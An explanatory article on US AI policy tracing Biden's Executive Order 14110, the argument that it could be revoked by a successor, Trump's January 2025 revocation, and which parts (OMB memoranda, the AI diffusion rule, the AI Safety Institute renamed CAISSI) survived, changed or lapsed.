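# The argument that Biden's AI executive order could be undone "with the stroke of a pen"

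## The 2023 order and the warning that it could be undone

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) on 30 October 2023. It was the United States government's main statement of policy on artificial intelligence (AI) until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it within hours of returning to the White House (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In the fifteen months between, academics, lawyers and journalists repeatedly pointed out that the next president could cancel the order without anyone else's approval, because Congress had never put it into law. The common shorthand for this is that a president can undo such an order "with the stroke of a pen".

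### Executive orders and statutes

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Courts and Congress nevertheless accept them as part of the office, as the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress delegated it. The president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

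Executive orders appeal to presidents because they are fast. A president can issue one without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or for an agency to complete the notice and comment that normally precede a binding regulation. The next president can revoke it just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) illustrates this with a notice about union membership. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

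Congress can keep a policy from changing with each president by writing it into a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. It had done this with AI policy before. During his first term, Trump signed an order that called for plans on technical standards and on building an AI workforce, and Congress then codified it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, as Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) noted. Congress did not codify Biden's order.

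### What the order contained

EO 14110 ran to nearly 20,000 words, according to Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, and most of them set out tasks for the government. The blog post *On the Executive Order*, based on a reading of the whole text, found that it chiefly demanded "a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements. GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, put the figure at over 100.

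A typical requirement named an official, a task and a deadline. *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and for "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies on the president's behalf, had 150 days to tell them how to manage their use of AI. Further sections dealt with visas for AI specialists, a pilot programme of shared research resources, and a study of AI's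 effects on the labour market; *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) goes through them one by one.

Even within government, the order's reach was limited. Its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, which the president controls less directly. Biden could only encourage them to take part.

A few provisions applied to private companies. The most important relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets presidents influence domestic industry for national defence. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department was to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", defined in the order as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk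 to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how securely, and the results of red-team tests.

Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, reporting requirements depended on computing power. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power. No model exceeded the main threshold at the time. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, cited an estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4,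 then the most capable public model, with about a fifth of that threshold. An administration official had said the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

This provision only required companies to report information. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. Two other provisions affected private firms indirectly. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but these rules would not bind anyone until the department made them final. He also told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework.

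Critics objected to the use of the DPA from the start. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, called it "very aggressive" and open to legal challenge, though he doubted that companies already cooperating with the White House would sue. *One Year Into Biden's AI Order* (Wang, 2024) reports testimony from a March 2024 House subcommittee hearing, where Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production into one for restraining it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute denied that the statute lets a president manage an industry on an "ongoing" basis. These objections concerned Biden's authority to impose the reporting duty, which is a separate issue from the worry that a successor would lift it. A statute requiring the reports would have addressed both.

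### The argument, premise by premise

Commentators seldom spelled the warning out in full. Its complete form has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone.
2. Congress had not codified EO 14110.
3. A successor was likely to revoke it.
4. Revocation would undo the policy.

Therefore, AI policy that is meant to last needs a statute.

Many of the people who issued the warning stated only the first two premises before drawing the conclusion. The first is settled law, subject to the ordinary limits on presidential power. The second was a matter of record. *AI Pulse Check*, a November 2024 briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, noted that members of Congress had introduced more than a hundred AI bills in the past year and had passed nothing notable.

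By themselves, though, the two show only that a successor *could* revoke the order. That is true of every uncodified order, including some that have lasted for generations. Harry Truman desegregated the armed forces by executive order in 1948, and no later president reversed it. A successor who opposes an order also has to act to undo it. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, presented this as an advantage in 2008, when he described a new order on budget earmarks as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with".

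The argument therefore needs its third premise, and the evidence for that premise grew stronger over time. In the autumn of 2023, it was a guess about an election a year away. In July 2024, the Republican platform called the order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, which made the premise about as likely as a Trump victory. After the November election, it was close to certain.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which treats the order and the policy as one thing and received the least attention. Signing an order does not guarantee that anything happens, as the Congressional Research Service observed of Obama's 2009 order on closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open fifteen years later. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who had followed the earlier executive orders on AI, told Scientific American that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than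 half of the actions those orders required. Since signing an order is not enough to put a policy into effect, it is doubtful that revoking the order is enough to end the policy, especially where agencies have already done the work.

### Who gave the warning, and in what form

The warning dates from the week of the signing, when Scientific American wrote that executive orders "can be easily reversed", and both Ho and Jennifer King, a privacy specialist at Stanford, said that legislation would have to follow. Lifeboat Foundation's *Three things to know about the White House’s executive order on AI*, a repost of an MIT Technology Review article by Tate Ryan-Mosley and Melissa Heikkilä, also said that a future president could overturn such orders at any time. Neither magazine predicted that one would. Toner also thought that Biden had left the next move to Congress, but for a different reason.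 She was concerned about the limits of a president's power, which does not extend to matters such as how police forces and courts use AI. A successor who supported the order would have faced the same limits.

Robert Brunner, an associate dean at the University of Illinois's business school, came much closer to the whole argument in *What impact will the Biden administration's executive order have on AI development?*, an interview with Phil Ciciora of the university's news bureau on 15 November 2023. Brunner said the trouble with executive orders is "that they're not permanent". He said a new president in January 2025 could overturn this one together with "all of its policy implications", and that legislation would matter far more in the end. This states the fourth premise outright, but Brunner did not explain how a revocation would affect work that agencies had already finished. He left the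 third premise as a conditional, since no one could yet know whether it would prove true.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, is sometimes cited in support of the argument, but he was making a related one. In February 2024 he told Semafor that an executive order "has its limits", and that without a federal statute nobody could be fully confident that the safety standards were binding. He did not mention revocation. He was defending his own bill on large AI models, and because he did not expect Congress to act, he used the limits of executive orders to argue for state legislation.

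Opponents of the order also cited its impermanence. *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* recalls that Trump reversed a batch of Obama's orders on his first day and Biden a batch of Trump's. It compares building technology under such conditions to working under the constant threat of a reorganisation, and treats the instability as a reason not to issue the order at all. Thierer made a similar argument when the Republican platform appeared. In a statement reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he argued that Biden had derailed a growing bipartisan effort in Congress by acting alone. If he was right, the order was partly responsible for the argument's second premise, the lack of legislation. This is hard to test because nobody knows what Congress would have passed without the order, though Congress's record on technology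 legislation gives little reason to expect much.

The largest public appeal for a statute concerned one institution, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which NIST had set up after the order to test advanced models and develop standards. In July 2024, more than 45 organisations asked senators to make it permanent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech leaders, AI innovators underscore importance of AI Safety Institute*. A second letter, dated 21 October, went to the leaders of both chambers and was signed by more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as groups that usually press such companies for stricter safeguards, such as Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*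 (2024) announced the letter the next day.

In the letter, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, asked Congress to authorise and fund the institute before the end of the year. They argued mainly that other countries were founding their own safety institutes and might end up writing the rules, and that a statute would bring "much needed certainty" to NIST's role. They mentioned neither EO 14110 nor the possibility that Trump would repeal it. The closest Jason Oxman, the head of ITI, came to the subject was to speak of "permanently authorizing" the institute in the Americans for Responsible Innovation release. The signatories may have avoided the subject out of tact, since the election was two weeks away and they would have to work with whoever won. The letter is evidence that a broad coalition wanted codification, but weaker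 evidence that fear of revocation was the motive.

Carolyn Wang's article for Tech Policy Press, published on 30 October 2024, the order's first anniversary, was the most careful treatment before the vote. Wang fully accepted the first premise, that a president can rescind an order on entering office. To work out what rescission would affect, she divided the order into tasks with deadlines and aims without deadlines. Agencies had already reported on the tasks due at 90, 180 and 270 days. Rescission could still affect the long-term aims, such as recruiting AI specialists into government, and the tasks with late deadlines. The 450-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after the inauguration. Wang also noted that the requirement for each agency to appoint a chief AI officer did not rest on the order alone, because OMB had included it in a memorandum in March 2024. On her account, the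 fourth premise was true of some parts of the policy and doubtful for others.

Clifford Chance published its briefing after Trump had won the election. The firm advised its clients that EO 14110 was "only an executive order" without "the durability of legislation", and that the new administration could overturn it. It also presented the appeal to codify AISI alongside concerns that repealing the order might lead to the institute being dismantled, a connection the October letter had not made. The firm repeated the Biden administration's claim to have completed every action scheduled for the first year, more than a hundred in all, but did not discuss how much of that work a repeal would affect.

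## How the order was revoked, and what revocation can and cannot do

### The pledge

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed EO 14110, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office. Brunner had described revocation as a possibility in November. Now the leading candidate for the Republican nomination had promised it, and anyone who repeated Brunner's warning in 2024 could have cited that promise. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and called for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

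An order can survive a change of president if the new president hasn't promised to revoke it. Biden never revoked the two orders on AI that Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020. Trump took six months to revoke an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, doing so on 23 July according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. That order was as easy to cancel as EO 14110, but it had not existed during the campaign and Trump had promised nothing about it.

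Even an explicit promise did not guarantee quick action. The Congressional Research Service observes that candidates' talk of "day one" is often rhetorical. A president can act that quickly only if someone has drafted the order before the inauguration, as someone had in this case.

### What Trump signed on 20 and 23 January

Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on 20 January, revoking EO 14110 along with other Biden orders and memoranda. He later put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is the fifty-ninth item on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's opening statement of reasons deals with diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and does not mention AI.

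One line in Trump's order was legally enough to revoke EO 14110, because Congress had not codified it. Congress did codify a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and Richards explains that a president who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute. An order can take effect before it is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so Trump did not have to wait for his to be printed there on 28 January.

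On the same day, Trump froze unfinished regulations. The White House's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025) told agencies not to propose or issue any rule until a Trump appointee approved it, and to withdraw any rule sent to the Federal Register but not yet published. It also told them to consider postponing published rules for 60 days. Trump defined "rule" to include proposals and guidance documents. Such freezes are routine. Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden each imposed one on taking over from the other party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024).

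Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed a second order, which dealt only with AI. Accounts of the revocation often confuse the two orders, and the administration added to the confusion. The White House fact sheet for the second order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), said that "today's" order revoked Biden's. The opening section of the second order itself, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), also mentions revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives". But the order later refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which shows that Biden's order had already been revoked. The notes to the US Code attribute the revocation to EO 14148 and date it to 20 January. Fortune (2025) reported the sequence correctly that week, with the rescission on Monday and the new order on Thursday.

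The error persists in the national AI policy database of the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database dates EO 14179 to 20 January and credits it with revoking both Biden's order and "all actions taken under it". The wrong date does little harm, but the claim about "all actions" is more serious because Trump's own text contradicts that claim, and because it assumes the argument's fourth premise, that cancelling the order undid the policy.

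### Why Trump needed more than a revocation

Revoking an executive order releases officials from any tasks it assigned that they have not yet completed. It does not withdraw guidelines they have published or repeal regulations they have issued, because those are separate acts that usually rest on the agency's own legal powers. To undo them, a president has to give a further instruction. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on how agencies make regulations in 2009, Richards notes, he used the same document to tell OMB and the agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them.

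Trump twice ordered a review of actions taken under cancelled directives. In EO 14148, he asked his domestic and economic policy advisers to review everything the government had done under the 78 cancelled documents, and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". He also asked the National Security Advisor to review Biden's national security memoranda, a separate class of directive that included one on AI from October 2024. This first review covered subjects from vaccines to Arctic drilling and had no standard specific to AI.

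EO 14179 set up a process for undoing what agencies had done under EO 14110. Trump declared it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to identify any agency actions under the old order that might conflict with that policy. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or to *propose* doing so. Until they finished, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. Trump named no policy he considered an obstacle apart from two OMB memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. He gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise the memoranda, but set no deadline for the wider review.

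In the paragraph on the review, Trump twice limited agency heads to actions "consistent with applicable law". The phrase is standard in executive orders, but it mattered here because an agency head could legally cancel some of the work done under EO 14110 that afternoon, while other kinds of action would have taken months to undo.

### How a new administration undoes each kind of action

How easily a new president can change a policy depends on whether it took the form of an order, a policy statement or a rule. The Congressional Research Service made this point when Trump first succeeded Obama, in work that the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* summarises.

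Memoranda and guidance are nearly as easy to cancel as orders. An agency does not have to consult the public before withdrawing guidance unless a statute requires it, and OMB can replace a memorandum to agencies by issuing another. But courts sometimes intervene. DACA, a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, rested on a memorandum, yet in 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end it. The Department of Homeland Security had failed to consider how much people had come to rely on the programme. OMB's AI memoranda governed agencies' own conduct, so outsiders had far less to rely on and a similar challenge would have been hard to bring.

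A new administration can decline to finish a proposed rule. Commerce had drafted two rules for AI companies under EO 14110, one on reports from developers of large models and the other on cloud providers' foreign customers. Both were still proposals on 20 January, so the freeze was enough to stop them.

A final rule is much harder to remove. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies act, defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". An agency that wants to repeal a rule must therefore generally publish a proposal, take public comments, consider them and publish a new final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. OMB also reviews significant changes. Anyone who believes the agency broke this procedure can ask a court to review the result, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*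 (2026) explains. Since a 2022 appeals court ruling, a rule has counted as final once the Federal Register puts it on public display, which can be days before it appears in print.

Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, report that courts generally treat a delay to a rule's effective date or compliance deadline as an amendment, which requires the same procedure as rescinding the rule. This may be why Trump told agencies only to "consider" postponing published rules, and only where the law allowed.

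The agency must also be able to defend its reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the safety agency had not adequately explained it. The Court set out the present test in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). An agency must explain why it is departing from its earlier policy, and show that the new one fits the statute, has "good reasons" behind it and is better in the agency's own view. If the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old rule, or if people have seriously relied on the old rule, the agency must address that too. Courts apply the same scrutiny to a repeal as to a new rule, but a change of president is not a sufficient explanation.

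An agency can move more quickly by skipping advance comment if it has "good cause", for instance because consultation would be impracticable. It can then issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. Congress can also pass a resolution cancelling a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which provides a fast-track vote, particularly in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same".

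EO 14110 had left most of its policy in weak legal forms: reports, guidance, memoranda and unfinished rules. If Commerce had finished the reporting rule in 2024, Trump could still have revoked the order on his first day, but Commerce would have had to repeal the rule separately.

### The AI diffusion rule

The fate of another Biden policy suggests how much protection that would have given. On 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI diffusion rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Commerce issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not EO 14110, so neither the revocation nor the review in EO 14179 applied to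 it. The regulatory freeze came too late to stop the rule from taking effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

On 13 May, two days before that deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It had not consulted the public or published a repeal. Commerce wrote on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

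The GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May 2026, examined the effect of the press release. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process of repeal and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government's collection of rules in force. GAO agreed that the rule "remains legally in effect". But it found that a blanket refusal to enforce a rule is itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because it suspends the obligations of every company concerned. Commerce should therefore have submitted the policy to Congress before applying it. Commerce argued that it was merely telling the public how it meant to use its discretion, but GAO rejected this because the department could not point to any further step that would make the decision more final. The ruling gave Congress grounds to review the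 policy, but it did not oblige Commerce to start enforcing the old rule.

The delay in the formal repeal had more to do with deciding what should replace the Biden system than with public consultation. Export control law lets Commerce change these rules without prior notice and comment, as the department noted in a document about a different export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its published plans, Commerce had described that rule as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion framework.

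Commerce repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule meant mainly to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the repeal. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports it, listing the control on model weights and several licence exceptions among the deleted provisions.

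The diffusion rule legally outlasted EO 14110 by 22 months, but in practice it lasted less than four months into the new administration, and exporters never had to comply with its main requirements. Publishing Biden's policy as a regulation therefore protected its text much better than its effect. An ordinary rule might have held out longer, particularly if companies had already adapted to it or someone with standing had sued to have it enforced, but Commerce abandoned this one before those requirements applied. The long gap between the rule's practical and legal end also left companies uncertain. Some provisions had restated earlier guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which of them remained valid.

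Commerce's deletions left in place a licence exception for the manufacture of advanced computing equipment and the worldwide reach of a rule that applies US export controls to certain foreign-made chips. The public can comment on the November measure until 19 January 2027.

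## What survived, what was rewritten and what lapsed

Within days of the revocation, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the two groups behind the October 2024 letter on AISI, published a forecast of the effects. ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* sorts the products of EO 14110 into standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations. ARI expected the standalone projects to survive because agencies had already finished them, and considered everything else more vulnerable. It called the immediate impact of the revocation "limited". Each product's later fate depended largely on whether Congress had already asked for the work and whether the new administration wanted it.

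| Part of the policy | Authority behind it | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | NIST kept it and was still revising it in August 2026 |
| Generative AI Profile | EO 14110 | The revocation did not withdraw it |
| OMB memorandum on using AI (M-24-10) | Two earlier statutes and EO 14110 | OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 and kept most of its structure |
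| OMB memorandum on buying AI (M-24-18) | An earlier statute and EO 14110 | OMB replaced it with M-25-22 in April 2025 |
| Reports from developers of large models | Defense Production Act | The regulatory freeze stopped the proposed rule |
| Reports on cloud providers' foreign customers | Emergency economic powers | The regulatory freeze stopped the proposed rule |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | EO 14110 | The revocation did not close it; its planned end was January 2026 |
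| National security memorandum of October 2024 | A separate presidential directive | Trump left it in place and ordered a review |
| Data-centre order of January 2025 | A separate executive order | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department's existing powers | It still operates, under its third name |

### Technical documents

The AI Risk Management Framework is NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Congress directed NIST to write such a guide in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains. NIST published it nine months before Biden signed EO 14110, so it never depended on the order.

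The Generative AI Profile survived. Biden told NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST finished it in July 2024. ARI listed the profile among the projects "already out in the world" and said these would probably last unless the new administration had specific objections.

In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration did tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but it did not ask for changes to its four functions. More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST still described the revision as "in progress". NIST may also have to adjust the profile once the framework changes.

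### The OMB memoranda

ARI was more pessimistic about OMB's guidance on how agencies use AI. EO 14179 had singled it out for revision, and the guidance restricted "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, a framing the Trump administration seemed keen to drop. OMB issued the replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. When the White House (2025) announced them, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

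The Trump administration's memorandum on agency use of AI kept much of the Biden-era text it replaced. Biden's budget director had required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of its uses of AI and follow minimum safeguards where AI affected people's rights or safety (Young 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Trump's budget director kept all of these requirements. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025) gave agencies 60 days to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer and repeated the inventory requirement with the same exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also repeated, almost word for word, a requirement that agencies publish plans for complying with the memorandum every two years until 2036. Its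 minor changes included letting smaller agencies appoint a chief AI officer one civil service grade lower than before and giving larger ones 90 days instead of 60 to convene an AI governance board.

Vought merged Young's two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact AI". It covers any system whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. He presumed that certain uses qualify, such as identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and deciding who remains eligible for government benefits. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, write an impact assessment and have an employee who did not help develop the system review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and keep a human responsible for it. It must also offer people affected by the system's decisions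 human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards, and Vought told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

Chief AI officers can waive a safeguard if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. Young had already given them that power, although the National Law Review lists waivers among the main differences in the revised memoranda.

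Vought's cuts to the officers' list of duties concerned equity. Young had asked them to promote "equity and inclusion" in how agencies govern AI, to favour uses that led to "equitable outcomes", and to carry out duties from a separate Biden order on racial equity. Vought's list contains none of these. He also cut "equitableness" from the description of what can go wrong when an agency relies on AI. Young had named eight qualities that a decision might lose: efficacy, safety, equitableness, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness and lawfulness. Vought kept the other seven in the same order.

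Vought kept the protections against unlawful discrimination. Agencies must still watch for AI systems that may be violating civil rights law, and their impact assessments must describe any data about legally protected groups. He tied these protections to the AI in Government Act of 2020, which may explain why he kept them while removing duties that came from Biden's orders.

M-25-22 replaced the second memorandum, M-24-18 on buying AI. The summary of procurement policy in M-25-21 directs agencies to retain rights over government data, avoid contracts that tie them to one supplier, and buy American AI where the law allows. The new guidance is based on the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 as well as on EO 14179.

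Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the risk-based principles and the inventories to two executive orders from Trump's first term. The new administration was therefore keeping some of Trump's own earlier policy, which makes it hard to tell how much of the continuity came from the statutes and how much from his preferences.

### The reporting rules

The two rules for private companies fared worst. The freeze stopped both before they were finished. One, which Commerce proposed in September 2024, would have required developers to report regularly. ARI thought it was unlikely to survive in its existing form because some Republicans in Congress already objected to its use of the Defense Production Act.

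A January 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to supply details of each foreign customer's identity. Biden had authorised Commerce to use the president's emergency economic powers for this purpose.

The argument's fourth premise, that revocation would undo the policy, is closest to true for the reporting requirement. Biden's lawyers read the Defense Production Act as allowing Commerce to demand reports from developers, but the Act did not oblige a later administration to demand them.

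The government has since relied on companies' consent to learn about their most advanced models. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. In November 2026 Commerce returned to the problem of foreign customers with an export rule that directly restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips, instead of making cloud providers report their customers.

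### The research pilot and two presidential directives

The National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. Biden ordered it in EO 14110, and the National Science Foundation runs it. ARI did not expect the pilot to close immediately, although the revocation had cancelled the instruction to create it. It thought staff would probably continue existing projects while waiting for a review, but might not accept new ones or sign new contracts. The pilot was already due to end in January 2026.

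EO 14110 had also called for the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which Trump left in place pending a review. ARI pointed out that much of the guidance under the memorandum relied on work by AISI, whose future was uncertain. In M-24-10, Young had mentioned the planned memorandum when explaining which policies govern AI in national security systems. Vought left the national security memorandum out of the corresponding note in M-25-21 and referred agencies to guidelines from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, a small sign that the new administration relied little on Biden's directive.

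Biden's order to speed up the construction of AI data centres on federal land was exempt from the first revocation, but it lasted only until July 2025.

### From AISI to CAISSI

Despite the fears Clifford Chance had reported, AISI's legal connection to EO 14110 was weaker than many people assumed. Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and its staff helped with the standards and guidelines Biden had asked for. But Commerce had created it within NIST under long-standing powers, as ARI explained in January 2025, so its staff could continue working until Trump told Commerce to change course. ARI warned that the institute would still face close scrutiny because the revocation had removed the policy that justified it.

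By then the institute had been testing models for several months. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) says that in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In November it published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber capabilities, software development and the model's safeguards. The institute's researchers got around those safeguards with publicly available methods. An evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

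The first serious threat to the institute was the loss of staff. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees from NIST's staff of roughly 3,400. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that most of AISI's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. He wrote that AISI had survived the revocation but now seemed "effectively done for anyway". Neither NIST nor Commerce responded to his request for comment.

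In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. ARI had predicted in January that the institute would get a new name stressing innovation and American leadership. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean the centre deals only with systems more capable than humans.

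Its purpose has changed more than its methods. In 2023 Commerce tasked AISI with developing standards for safe AI, helping to authenticate AI-generated content and providing places to test models. The current list of tasks, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, begins with security guidelines and voluntary standards, followed by agreements with developers and tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Newer tasks include comparing American systems with those of adversaries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Authenticating AI-generated content is no longer on the list.

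The centre still tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI's inclusion is notable because Meyer had listed it among the companies that did not join the institute's early work.

The centre is fragile as an organisation. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since been acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.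 Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think it might bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre's work was still appearing in October and November 2026, so the Associated Press's report that November that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents, which NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency released in October, working with the National Security Agency. The same month, the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the centre issued draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra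 ability a person gains from using AI, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

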